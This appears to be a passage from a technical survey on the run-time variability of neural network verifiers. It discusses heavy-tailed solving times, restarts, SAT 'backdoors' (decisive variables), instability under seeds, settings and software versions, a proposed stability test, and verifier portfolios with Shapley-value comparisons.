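To explain why some runs on large problems are very short, Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003) proposed in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* that many practical problems have a small set of decisive variables, which they called a *backdoor*. Once the solver gives these variables the right values, a fast simplification procedure finds values for all the rest.

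The backdoor sizes reported here are the fewest variables the solver had to set before simplification solved the rest of the problem. A logistics problem with 6,783 variables had a backdoor of 12. Four other problems, with between 1,235 and 8,704 variables, had backdoors of 14 to 53. A solver that knew the 12 variables in advance would have to try at most 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of their values.

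A solver does not know in advance which variables are decisive, and finding a small set of them, called a backdoor, is itself a hard problem in general. A run is short if the solver's heuristic picks the decisive variables early. If it starts with other variables and gets a decisive one wrong, it may try an exponential number of combinations that cannot work. Williams and colleagues proved that the tail of the run-time distribution is at least as heavy as a power law when the backdoor is small enough and the heuristic has a constant chance of picking a backdoor variable at each step.

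Those measurements come only from problems that have a solution. A proof that no solution exists needs a *strong backdoor*, a set of variables for which the fast procedure settles every combination of values, not just one. In a neural network, this would be a set of neurons for which the bounds settle the property under every on/off pattern. For the earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and the claim f(x) < 1.5, the first neuron alone is a strong backdoor. Fixing it on or off splits the region at x = 0, which settles the claim if the verifier also applies the condition on x to the second neuron. The size of a backdoor therefore depends on the bounding method as well as the network.

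### Restarts

If short runs are common and long ones are very long, a solver can save time by stopping a run early and restarting with a new seed. If it stops each run after time c, and a run has probability q of finishing by then, the chance that n runs in a row all fail to finish is (1 − q)^n. This falls exponentially with n, so the total time no longer has a heavy tail, and its expected value is at most c/q.

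In the model with p = 1/2 and k = 2, a single run has a 1 in 32 chance of giving no answer within 20 units of time. Restarting after every unit gives 20 attempts, each with an even chance of success, and reduces the chance of no answer to about one in a million. In a 2000 study, Gomes and colleagues saw a similar effect on a Latin square of order 20. With 300 backtracks in total, the solver failed about 70% of the time without restarts and about 0.01% of the time when it restarted every 4 backtracks.

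The choice of c matters a great deal. These are their results on a logistics problem, with costs in backtracks:

| Restart after | Chance that one run succeeds | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

At the best setting, more than 99% of the individual runs fail, but they are so short that this hardly matters. Restarts cut the solving time for this problem from 108 minutes to 95 seconds. On a circuit-design problem, the original solver had found no solution in 24 hours, and the version with restarts took 165 seconds on average. But on a block-stacking problem where the researchers saw no sign of a heavy tail, restarts only cut the time from 30 minutes to 23.

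Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman worked out the theory in 1993. If the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to restart at one fixed interval. If it is unknown, a solver can use runs of lengths

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

After every two runs of one length, the schedule adds a run of twice that length. The first 15 runs spend 8 units of time on each of the four lengths, so the solver never spends too much of its time on a single guess about the right length. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which applies the idea to robot path planning, gives a bound on the schedule's running time when the distribution is unknown. If the best strategy takes an expected time R, the schedule takes at most a constant times R log R, and no method that lacks the distribution can guarantee a better rate. Gomes and colleagues found that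 in practice the schedule often took too long to reach useful run lengths.

### Why restarts help less with proofs

Most of these gains come from problems where the solver searches for a solution. In neural network verification, this corresponds to searching for a counterexample. To return "verified", a verifier must instead rule out counterexamples in every branch.

Restarts help only if some runs are much shorter than others. If every proof of a property takes between 500 and 700 seconds, whatever the seed, a verifier that restarts every 100 seconds will never finish, because each restart discards the branches already closed. Even a restart after 600 seconds wastes time, since the run would have finished within another 100.

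The available evidence suggests that running times vary less when a solver is proving that a problem has no solution. In 2000, Gomes and colleagues found heavy-tailed running times on most of the larger solvable problems they tried, but on none of the unsolvable ones. Running times on the two unsolvable Latin squares they plotted fitted a gamma and a normal distribution, neither of which has a heavy tail. The 2005 experiments used only solvable problems, so they do not test this.

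Run times for proofs could still have heavy tails. Suppose a verifier could close a tree by splitting 10 decisive neurons, which gives at most 1,024 final cases. If it first splits 5 irrelevant neurons on every path, it may have to repeat the same work 32 times. If a random choice at the start of a run decides how many irrelevant neurons come first, each one doubles the number of cases, as in the model with k = 2. If the verifier instead chooses randomly in each branch, lucky and unlucky choices tend to average out over the tree.

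Restarts can also help with proofs if the solver keeps what it has learned. *Learning-Sensitive Backdoors with Restarts* analyses logic solvers that record a new constraint after each dead end. For one class of these solvers, allowing restarts can make the backdoor exponentially smaller, because the solver restarts with its learned constraints and can build a different proof. To benefit, a neural network verifier would need a similar way to carry results from one run to the next, which changing the seed alone does not provide.

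### Many seeds on one instance, or many instances with one seed

A heavy tail over seeds means that solving times for one instance vary widely from run to run. Published results for verifiers usually show the solving times of many instances, each run once. *How much backtracking does it take to color random graphs?* recounts how researchers on graph colouring once confused these two kinds of variation. They found very long running times in collections of random graphs and at first concluded that many of the graphs were exceptionally hard. Experiments with many seeds on one graph then produced the same kind of tail. Gomes and colleagues reported in 2005 that renaming the variables was often enough to make an "exceptionally hard" problem easy.

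One run per instance cannot distinguish between the explanations, as an example with two imaginary verifiers shows. Each verifier runs once on each of 3,200 instances, with a time limit of 16 units.

- Verifier A has no randomness. Each instance has its own fixed solving time of 1, 2, 4, 8 units and so on. Half of the instances take 1 unit, a quarter take 2, an eighth take 4, and the shares keep halving.
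- Verifier B finds all instances equally hard. On every run it draws a solving time at random, with those same probabilities.

Verifiers A and B both leave about 100 instances unsolved, and their plots of solved instances against time look the same. If the user reruns each verifier's unsolved instances with a new seed and the same time limit, A solves none and B solves about 97. An "unknown" from A therefore means that the instance is hard for that verifier, while one from B means only that the run was unlucky.

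In practice, running times across instances have long tails. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, ran eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with a time limit of one hour per instance. At least one of the five verifiers that run on ordinary processors solved 1,913 of the instances from digit classifiers with ReLU neurons. VeriNet, one of the five, solved 1,799 of these. Its average time over all 1,913 was 263 seconds, with each unsolved instance counted as 3,600 seconds. By these figures, the solved instances took about 52 seconds on average, and the 114 unsolved ones (6%) account for more than four-fifths of the total time.

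How hard these instances are depends partly on the verifier, since only 42 of the 1,913 were solved by all five. But these differences between verifiers don't show how much one verifier's running time would vary with its random seed.

Some differences in running time don't depend on the random seed. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes an early verifier that translated the question into an optimisation problem with some yes/no variables. With one of the verifier's optimisations switched off, it explored a median of 105 cases per image but a mean of 1,279, so a minority of images accounted for most of the cases. The paper also compares two networks with the same architecture but different training. One averaged 3.5 seconds per image and had 121 unstable neurons on average, out of 4,804, while the other averaged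 136 seconds and had 546. The number of unstable neurons depends on the network, the image and the bounding method, so a network that is slow because it has many of them would probably be slow under every seed.

Pooled times can also include runs that hardly searched. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports the times of several verifiers on a benchmark of neural network code, with a limit of 900 seconds. More than half of the inconclusive results came at the time limit, but almost a third came within the first few seconds, because many verifiers rejected the instance. A count of "unknown" answers that combines timeouts with these early rejections is a poor measure of the tail of the search times.

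### What carries over to neural network verifiers

Branch and bound on neurons has the main features of the model. Heuristics choose the splits, and a poor choice near the top of the tree can multiply the work below it. The effect of search order also varies widely between instances. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary branch-and-bound search with the version of Oliva that always takes the most promising branch. Oliva was 81 times faster on one instance and about 50 times slower on another, with a median speed-up of 2.2. Each ratio compares only two search orders on one instance, which is far too little data to show the shape of a tail.

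Verifier run times may have lighter tails than those in Gomes and colleagues' experiments. Their solvers explored one branch to the bottom before trying the next, so one early mistake could trap a run for a long time. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN works on thousands of branches at once, so a single bad branch is less likely to hold up the search for a counterexample, although this does not help if every branch inherits the same poor split.

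The effect of a seed also depends on what the verifier randomises. If the seed only sets the starting points of the counterexample search, a true property may take almost the same time to prove under every seed. For a false property, if each random start has a 1% chance of leading to a counterexample, the chance of finding none falls exponentially, to 37% after 100 starts and 0.7% after 500. Gomes and colleagues saw a similarly light tail on the logistics problem with Walksat, a solver that starts from a random guess and improves it step by step.

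Measuring a neural network verifier's solving times over many seeds on one instance could settle how far the comparison holds, but a literature search found no published distribution of such times. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of test problems for verifiers, includes an experiment that ran α,β-CROWN under five seeds, but it reports the answers and not the times.

Five seeds would be too few to detect a heavy tail. In the model with p = 1/2 and k = 2, about one run in 1,000 takes more than 1,000 units of time, so five runs have only a 1 in 200 chance of including one. With 10,000 runs, as in the Latin square experiment, about ten would take that long. Detecting it would also require a time limit far above the median, since a short limit would cut off the tail.

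A user who gets "unknown" cannot tell from that one run whether to try a new seed or allow more time. The user can test this on a sample of the instances that timed out, running each one again with several new seeds and, separately, once with a time limit equal to the total for those runs. If the new seeds solve more instances, short runs are common enough on that network for restarts to help. If only the longer runs succeed, the proofs or counterexamples probably need that much search, and a tighter bounding method is likely to help more than another seed.

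## Whether answers change with random seeds, settings and software versions

Two runs of a verifier on the same instance can follow different search paths if they use different random seeds, batch sizes, numbers of processor cores, graphics cards, settings files or versions of an outside optimiser.

### Where two runs part

Many differences between runs begin when a verifier scores the possible splits and two tie for best. In the earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the two neurons are mirror images, so their scores are equal and the verifier has to choose by an arbitrary rule, such as their order in the file. The choice doesn't matter in that example, but in a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, each choice affects the bounds and therefore the scores at the next split, so two runs that break one tie differently can end up with very different search trees.

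Lodi and Tramontani (*Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming*, 2013) trace much of the variation in optimisation solvers to ties between candidates' scores. They argue that a score that always identifies the best candidate may not exist, and would probably take too much computation if it did.

Rounding can create or break a tie. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the card, the software library and the batch size. Usually only the last digits change, but that is enough to reverse the order of two nearly equal scores.

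Other differences have more obvious causes:

- α,β-CROWN picks the starting points of its counterexample search at random.
- It also bounds branches in batches. With a large batch, the program commits itself to many splits before it sees any of the results. A smaller graphics card may force a smaller batch.
- When several threads share a search, the order in which they finish can decide which branch comes next.
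- Some verifiers pass part of the work to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN needs it for certain benchmarks. Gurobi has a seed of its own, and a support page by Gurobi warns that changing this seed is enough to make performance vary.
- The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition version separately and asks people to use the main version for anything else. A user who follows this advice is not running quite the program that won. The competition script also limits the tool to one processor core, as Le and Cao (2026) found in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*.

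### Five seeds on networks with planted counterexamples

*SoundnessBench* reports, in its appendix, an experiment that changed only the verifier's seed. The test networks contain planted counterexamples, so any "verified" answer on those instances is false. Of the four verifiers in the study, only α,β-CROWN accepts a seed as input, so the researchers ran it under five seeds on two small image networks with average-pooling layers.

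On one network, α,β-CROWN gave the same answers under every seed, so checking repeatability alone would not have revealed its errors. It wrongly reported every instance known to contain a counterexample as verified when it split on neurons, and 75% of them when it split on inputs, timing out on the rest. The cause was a fault in how it bounded pooling layers, which the developers have since fixed.

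On the other network, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for between 55.6% and 66.7% of the instances, depending on the seed. The paper attributes the variation to the random starting points. The two shares equal 5/9 and 6/9, so the difference may come from a single instance. The appendix gives only totals, which could hide further changes, because runs with two different seeds could each falsify six of nine instances but not the same six.

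So the answers that varied were correct, while the answers that never varied were false.

The appendix's labels for the two networks conflict with the paper's main results, which list no usable planted counterexample for one network and only one for the other. Shares such as 75% or 55.6% are impossible with so few counterexamples, so they probably belong to other networks in the set.

### Optimisation solvers under many seeds

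Five seeds on two networks are thin evidence, but researchers have measured some close relatives of neural network verifiers much more thoroughly. In mixed-integer programming, a solver looks for the best solution to a set of linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. It uses branch and bound, and a ReLU network fits its format exactly. For an unstable neuron with input z between l < 0 and u > 0 and output y, the constraints are

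y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0, so branching on a is the same as fixing the neuron on or off.

Lodi and Tramontani recount that one version of the solver CPLEX solved a sports-scheduling problem on a Linux machine without branching. The same code, compiled for a different type of computer, needed 1,426 branches. Thorsten Koch and colleagues solved each of 67 problems 100 times, shuffling the order of the variables and constraints. The slowest run took between 1.29 and 915 times as long as the fastest, depending on the problem.

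For a verifier, it matters more how often the solver switches between an answer and no answer. Lodi and Tramontani ran CPLEX with two seeds on 3,121 problems, with a limit of 10,000 seconds. CPLEX failed on 70 problems with both seeds and on another 52, or 1.7% of the total, with exactly one. All 52 were among the 236 problems that CPLEX solved with at least one seed and that took 1,000 seconds or more with at least one seed. In that group the share was 22%, so a low rate over a whole benchmark can hide a high rate among the hard problems.

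Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (2026), in *When Solvers Get Moody*, ran the solver SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 problems, with a four-hour limit. The seed also shuffled the variables and constraints. Many problems gave much the same result every time, but on one problem most runs took well under a minute while 11 reached the limit. Two of the 100 runs on another problem, an open one in the standard collection, solved it, one after about two minutes and the other after almost three hours. If each run has a 2% chance of solving it, a user would need 35 runs for an even chance of an answer.

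Instability depends on both the problem and the solver. On 388 problems that Adegbindin and colleagues also ran with Gurobi, the rank correlation between the two solvers' variability scores was 0.40. The researchers could partly predict variability from measurements taken before most of the search, with a rank correlation of 0.65 on problems held back for testing. The best predictors were signs that the first linear program had many equivalent solutions. According to *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (2026), these solutions give the same bound but can lead to different searches. This cause applies mainly to verifiers that use mixed-integer programming solvers, but ties between candidate splits can affect any verifier that branches.

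### Program proofs that fail after a harmless change

SMT solvers decide whether a logical formula, often with arithmetic in it, has a solution. Engineers use them to prove software correct. A proof succeeds when the solver reports UNSAT, meaning that no execution of the program breaks the rule being checked. This result corresponds to "verified" for a neural network. Developers often complain that a proof stops working after they rename a variable.

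Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, tested how three kinds of harmless change affect whether the solver Z3 succeeds, using 17,043 queries from six software projects. The changes were a new random seed, new variable names, and a new order for the statements in the query. For each query and each kind of change, they ran 60 variants with a limit of 60 seconds each. They counted a query as stable if the solver would succeed on at least 95% of all possible variants, unsolvable if it would succeed on fewer than 5%, and unstable in between. Sixty variants are enough for a clear case, because a query with a true success rate below 95% has less than a 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6% chance of passing all 60.

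With the newest Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. The highest share in any project was 5.0%, in a security program called Komodo. A second version of Komodo, with fewer features and written in a more restricted logic, had 0.5%. Raising the time limit from 60 to 150 seconds reduced the number of unsolvable queries but left the unstable share about the same in the two projects shown.

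Changing the seed was the least effective way to expose instability. In the worst project, 36.9% of the unstable queries proved unstable only when the researchers reordered the statements, and 6.8% only when they renamed variables. A test that varied only the seed would therefore have missed at least 43.7% of the unstable queries.

Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, ran 60,000 reordered variants through Z3 and a second solver, cvc5, with a 20-minute limit. Between 0% and 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the source of the queries. Among queries that at least one of the solvers had failed to solve, 1% to 29% were unstable. Queries that took longer on average also tended to vary more in solving time, relative to that average. Evans and colleagues point out that a query can look stable with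 a 20-minute limit and unstable with a shorter one, so a stability result applies only to the time limit used.

Some tools produce fewer unstable queries. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) applied the Mariposa test to projects written for Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct. At most one of 363 queries was unstable in one project, and 5 or 21 of 1,472 were unstable in another, depending on how much background information the queries included. This fits a finding by Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, that irrelevant material in queries accounts for 78% of the instability in existing query sets. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, suspect that much instability comes from engineering problems that developers can fix.

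Shah, Zhou and colleagues propose in *Instability Track for SMT-COMP* that the yearly competition for SMT solvers should score stability as well as speed. Neither of VNN-COMP's two tracks scores stability.

To apply the reordering test to a neural network verifier, one can shuffle the neurons within a hidden layer, or the channels of a convolutional layer, along with their weights. In exact arithmetic the network still computes the same function, but a verifier that breaks ties by position may now break them differently. The test also works on verifiers that have no seed option.

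### Tuned settings

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, measured how much Gurobi's settings affect two verifiers built on it, MIPVerify and Venus. An automatic search varied 62 settings on a small sample of instances from each benchmark. It then combined up to four sets of settings that did well on different instances, and the verifier ran these in parallel. The table compares these combinations with Gurobi's default settings at equal total processor time, 38,400 seconds per instance for MIPVerify and 14,400 for Venus. SDPdMLPA and mnistnet classify handwritten digits and have 10,000 instances each, and ACAS Xu has 172.

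| Verifier and network | Timeouts, default | Timeouts, tuned | Instances gained | Instances lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, SDPdMLPA | 17.66% | 14.96% | 378 | 108 |
| MIPVerify, mnistnet | 1.57% | 1.38% | 44 | 25 |
| Venus, SDPdMLPA | 9.76% | 6.10% | 379 | 15 |
| Venus, mnistnet | 1.63% | 0.58% | 115 | 10 |
| Venus, ACAS Xu | 1.75% | 1.17% | 1 | 0 |

Tuning reduced timeouts in every row, but on the digit networks it also lost answers that the default settings had found. For MIPVerify on SDPdMLPA, results switched on 486 instances but the net change was 270, so a report that gives only the two percentages leaves out almost half of the switches.

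The number of cores had an even larger effect than tuning in that case. With default settings, MIPVerify timed out on 17.66% of the instances when it had one core for 38,400 seconds, and on 21.29% when it had 32 cores for 1,200 seconds, a difference of 363 instances for the same total processor time. König reports a speed-up factor of 4.7 for the tuned settings, measured against the 32-core runs. Against the one-core runs, the same figures give a factor of 2.4. Both factors count each timeout as ten times the time limit.

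The search for good settings took 192 hours for each benchmark, plus validation time. A user with a new network would have to repeat the search or accept settings tuned for a different problem.

### New software versions

After an upgrade, a solver may also fail to answer queries it could answer before. Zhou and colleagues found 285 queries that were stable under version 4.8.5 of Z3 and unstable under version 4.8.8, released about a year later. They searched the 1,453 code changes between the two versions for the cause and found that two changes, of 10 and 21 lines, accounted for 192 of the 285 queries. Both affected only the order in which Z3 sorts the parts of an "or" statement. Z3's developers later merged a fix.

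*SoundnessBench* compares the versions of the verifier Marabou that entered VNN-COMP in 2023 and 2024. On instances without planted counterexamples, the newer version usually verified more. For the simplest convolutional networks, the number verified rose from 3 to 18 out of 40. But it fell from 4 to 3 out of 20 for the deepest fully connected networks, and from 2 to 1 out of 20 for networks with sigmoid neurons. The 2024 version did not support the benchmark's vision transformers, which the 2023 version had accepted. These are competition versions, so the differences may come from settings as well as code.

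A record of a run needs the exact code version, the settings file, and the versions of Gurobi and the libraries, because the verifier's version number is not enough to identify what ran. For example, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which contained the pooling fault. Both tools therefore gave the same kind of false answer, and the repair changed the results of both.

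### The seed used in training

The random seed used to train a network sets its starting weights and the order of the training examples. Changing this seed produces a different network, so a different verification result does not count as a changed answer in the sense used here.

Le and Cao trained ten networks for each of two tasks, changing only the random seed. They used α,β-CROWN to check 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image. The ten classifiers of handwritten digits were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, the verifier proved an average of 54.3% of the images robust, but the standard deviation was 28.9 points. On a task of recognising frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on ε, for the share of images proved robust.

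The digit result is too large to be a sampling effect, but the frost result is less clear. With 100 images, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points even if all ten networks are equally robust, and five of the six frost figures lie between 4.9 and 6.3. The study also counts only proofs, so some of the variation in both tasks may come from timeouts.

Le and Cao list 11 papers that report improvements of 2 to 10 points in verified robustness without giving confidence intervals. If each method was used to train only one network, a gain of that size could come from a lucky random seed.

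They also argue against training many networks and keeping the one with the highest verified share, because this amounts to tuning on the test data. That is a good objection to using the share to predict results on new images. When they split the 100 images into halves, the correlation between the networks' results on each half was about 0.96 or more for digits, but as low as 0.31 for frost. The objection does not affect the proofs, because if a sound verifier proves that a network is robust around 80 particular images, it is robust around those images however the developer chose it. The proofs stop applying when someone retrains the network, even with the same data and code.

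### Re-running until the answer is "verified"

Rerunning a sound verifier with different seeds until it reports "verified" is harmless, even though it looks like cherry-picking, because one proof is enough. If the verifier can be wrong, a single "verified" result may not be enough.

Suppose the property is false and each run has an independent chance q of reporting "verified" anyway. The chance that at least one of R runs does so is

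1 − (1 − q)^R.

To see the effect on a whole set of answers, suppose that 20% of the properties are false, q is 0.1%, each run has a 50% chance of proving a true property, and no run finds a counterexample.

| Runs per instance | Chance of a false "verified" when the property is false | Share of "verified" answers that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1 in 400 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1 in 43 |

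After ten runs the verifier has proved nearly all the true properties, so further runs add mostly false answers.

Independence between runs is a strong assumption. The pooling fault in α,β-CROWN produced the same false answers under all five seeds, so more runs would not have made the results worse. Faults that depend on timing or on the order of additions fit the formula better. Trying other settings or versions can be riskier than trying other seeds, because each one may use code with its own fault.

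A stricter user might accept an instance only if several runs verify it. If each run has probability q of being wrong, the chance that k runs are all wrong falls to q^k when faults are independent, but stays at q when the runs share a fault like the one in the pooling layers.

Reporting only the best runs distorts claims about how good a verifier is. Lodi and Tramontani cite a benchmark of 87 problems on which the best of five seeds cut the typical solving time by 31% for the solver Gurobi and 41% for the solver CPLEX, compared with the default seed. Comparing the best of five runs of a new method with a single run of an old one gives the new method an advantage of that size.

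Choosing the instances can have the same effect. Matteo Fischetti and Michele Monaci took 38 problems that CPLEX had found hard and added a constraint that ruled out no solutions. They did this in nine ways, and in eight of them CPLEX became faster, by 8% to 25%. The constraint had changed the order of the variables. Some problems were on the list only because the original order happened to be a bad one for CPLEX, so almost any change would have helped. A developer who tries new verifier settings only on instances that timed out will see the same kind of improvement, and will also miss any instances that the old settings solved in time but the new ones do not.

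### A stability test

The Mariposa method needs only small changes to work for neural network verifiers. A test could go as follows:

1. Take a random sample of instances from the intended use, including ones that the verifier has already solved.
2. Run each instance with several seeds and with several shuffled copies of the network. Keep the settings fixed.
3. Repeat this for each software version under consideration, on the same machine.
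4. Use the longest time limit of interest and record when each answer arrives, which normally also gives the results for every shorter limit.
5. Check every reported counterexample by running the original network on it.

The test produces two rates. If a version gives a definite answer in a of its n runs on an instance, the chance that two of those runs, picked at random, differ in whether they answered is

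d = 2a(n − a) / (n(n − 1)).

The average of d over all instances is the *answer-change rate*. With two runs per instance, it is the share of instances that switched, which was 1.7% in the CPLEX comparison. An instance that gets an answer in 57 of 60 runs has d = 9.7%. The equivalent figure for comparing two versions is the share of pairs, with one run from each version, in which only one run produced an answer.

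The *contradiction rate* is the share of instances with a contradiction, either within one version or between versions. Some answer changes are normal, but if even one contradiction has a valid counterexample, nobody should rely on the version that reported "verified" until someone has found the cause.

Running 100 instances 60 times each on two versions, with a limit of 600 seconds per run, would take up to 2,000 machine hours. Five runs of each would take at most 167 hours but would miss many unstable instances. If a verifier answers an instance in half of all runs, five runs have a 94% chance of including both a run with an answer and one without. The chance falls to 41% if it answers in 90% of runs, and to 10% if it answers in 98%. Adegbindin and colleagues suggest spending extra runs on the problems that appear most variable. A verifier's user could start with five runs and continue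 to 60 on instances whose outcome changed or that finished close to the limit.

The answer-change rate, d, should be reported with coverage, because a verifier can get a d of zero by returning "unknown" on every run. Suppose the solving times for an instance range from 50 to 200 seconds across runs. With a limit of 20 seconds every run returns "unknown", and with a limit of 300 seconds every run returns an answer, so d is zero in both cases. The result changes between runs only when the limit falls between 50 and 200 seconds.

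On one network with tanh neurons in *SoundnessBench*, the 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported that it had verified all ten instances with planted counterexamples. The 2024 version neither verified nor falsified any of them. The stability test would record ten changed answers and no contradictions, and a user who did not know about the counterexamples might conclude that the newer version was worse.

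## What running several verifiers together gains and costs

When a verifier returns "unknown", the user can try a different verifier instead of a new seed. A *portfolio* is a set of verifiers, or of runs of one verifier, applied to the same instance. Adding a verifier may increase the number of instances with an answer, and won't reduce it as long as the others keep their full time. But the added verifier may be wrong, so the user needs a rule for which answers to accept.

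### Parallel runs, schedules and selection

In 1997, Bernardo Huberman, Rajan Lukose and Tad Hogg proposed using portfolios, an idea from finance, to solve hard computing problems. An investor who buys shares in several companies takes less risk but gives up the chance of holding only the best one. A computer can likewise divide its time among several search programs. In their tests on graph colouring, a good mixture of programs had both a lower average solving time and a lower variance than one program alone.

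In 2001 Carla Gomes and Bart Selman showed that the best mixture of strategies depends on the number of processors. A strategy whose running time varies widely may be a bad choice for one processor but a good one when twenty processors each run a copy, because only the fastest copy has to finish.

With enough hardware, the user can run all the solvers at once and take the first answer. On a single machine, the solvers can take turns. If k solvers get equal shares of the machine, getting an answer takes k times as long as the fastest solver would need alone, but the user doesn't have to know in advance which solver that is.

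In the running times that Ladner and colleagues list for VNN-COMP 2026, alternating between verifiers would help on some instances and hurt on others. On two images from the benchmark of 60 hard instances, NeuralSAT needed about 14 seconds and α,β-CROWN about 69, so alternating between them would take about 28. On another image, α,β-CROWN needed 481 seconds and no other tool succeeded. Alternating with a second tool would double that to 962 seconds, so under a 600-second limit the result would be "unknown" instead of a proof.

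Verifiers that take turns need not get equal time. SuperSimple, the plain tool that never splits, found a counterexample for one image in 1.8 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 56. Running SuperSimple for the first ten seconds adds little time and catches cases like this one. Running verifiers simultaneously is less practical when they use a graphics processor, since one run takes up the whole card.

A user can also try to predict the best solver and run only that one. SATzilla, which Lin Xu, Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown described in 2008, did this for logic formulas. It measured features of each formula, such as the ratio of clauses to variables, used them to predict how long each solver would take, and ran the one with the shortest predicted time. It won several medals at the 2007 competition for these solvers. The early-stopping classifiers described above use similar features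 of verification instances.

### The arithmetic of independent runs

Suppose k runs are independent and each has a solving time with the same distribution as T. Then

P(all k unfinished at t) = P(T > t)^k.

For different solvers, the probability is the product of their separate probabilities. But k runs of length t use k times as much computing time as one run of length t, so a fair comparison fixes the total computing time and divides it equally among the runs.

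Take the heavy-tailed case P(T > t) = 1/t for t ≥ 1, with 100 units of computing in total.

| Runs | Length of each | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 4 | 25 | 1 in 390,625 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 100 | 1 | Certain |

The chance that all four runs of 25 units fail is (1/25)⁴, or about 2.6 in a million. The last row shows that the time can be divided into too many runs, because no run finishes in less than one unit.

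This gain depends on run times having a heavy tail. If an unfinished run has the same chance of finishing in every unit of time, then P(T > t) = e^(−λt), and k independent runs of length 100/k all fail with probability e^(−100λ), the same as one run of length 100. If every run takes about equally long, dividing the time can make all of them fail, as it can with restarts.

The gain also depends on the runs being independent. If four runs of 25 units each always take the same time, they do no better than one of them alone. The chance that they all fail is 1 in 25, four times that of a single run of 100 units.

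Some instances may be too hard for every run of the same verifier. Suppose 5% are, and the rest follow the 1/t law. One run of 100 units then leaves 5.95% of the instances unsolved, and four runs of 25 leave 5.0002%. The four runs remove nearly all the failures caused by bad luck, but these were less than a sixth of the single run's failures. More runs of the same verifier cannot help with the other 5%, but a different verifier can if its bounding method suits them.

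### How far verifiers complement each other

König measured this in the study of eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers mentioned earlier. Let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one verifier in the set V solves. The *marginal contribution* of a verifier v is

MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v),

which is the number of instances that only v solves. This number can mislead when two tools are alike. If A and B solve the same 100 instances and C solves 10 others, A and B each have a marginal contribution of 0 and C has 10, although dropping both A and B would lose 100 answers.

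The *Shapley value* corrects for this. Add the verifiers to an empty portfolio one at a time, count how many new instances v brings when it joins, and take the average over all n! possible orders:

φ(v) = (1/n!) · Σ [s(v and those before it) − s(those before it)].

For counts of solved instances, this is the same as giving each instance one point and splitting that point equally among the verifiers that solved it. A and B get 50 points each, and C gets 10.

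The table gives König's results for the five verifiers that run on CPUs, on ReLU networks with ε = 0.012. Each dataset has 2,500 instances, and each verifier had one hour per instance on a single core.

| Verifier | Digits: solved | Marginal | Shapley | CIFAR-10: solved | Marginal | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 618 | 841 | 31 | 330 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 600 | 76 | 8 | 28 |
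| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 312 | 400 | 0 | 117 |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 265 | 915 | 119 | 411 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 118 | 307 | 0 | 86 |
| At least one | 1,913 | | | 972 | | |

On the digit images, BaBSB solved the fewest instances but had the second-highest marginal contribution, which is the number of instances that no other verifier solved. The marginal contributions add up to 103, so 5% of the 1,913 instances were solved by only one verifier. On CIFAR-10 the share was 16%.

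Running several verifiers together helps less when they share the same total processor time as a single verifier. VeriNet and nnenum with half an hour each solved 1,817 digit instances, 1% more than VeriNet alone with an hour. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 instances, 5% more than Neurify alone.

Some of the differences between the verifiers come from software limitations rather than search. Each of the five verifiers stopped with an error other than running out of time or memory on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 instances. Most of the digit instances that Neurify missed came from networks whose input format it could not handle. A portfolio fills such gaps, but better software support for the networks would too.

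Among the three verifiers that use graphics processors, α,β-CROWN solved 2,247 of the 2,308 digit instances that any of them solved. The other two together also solved all 2,247, so its marginal contribution was zero. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB from the Oval framework solved 2,332 of the 2,364 instances that any of the three solved, so running all three could add at most 32 instances, or 1.4%.

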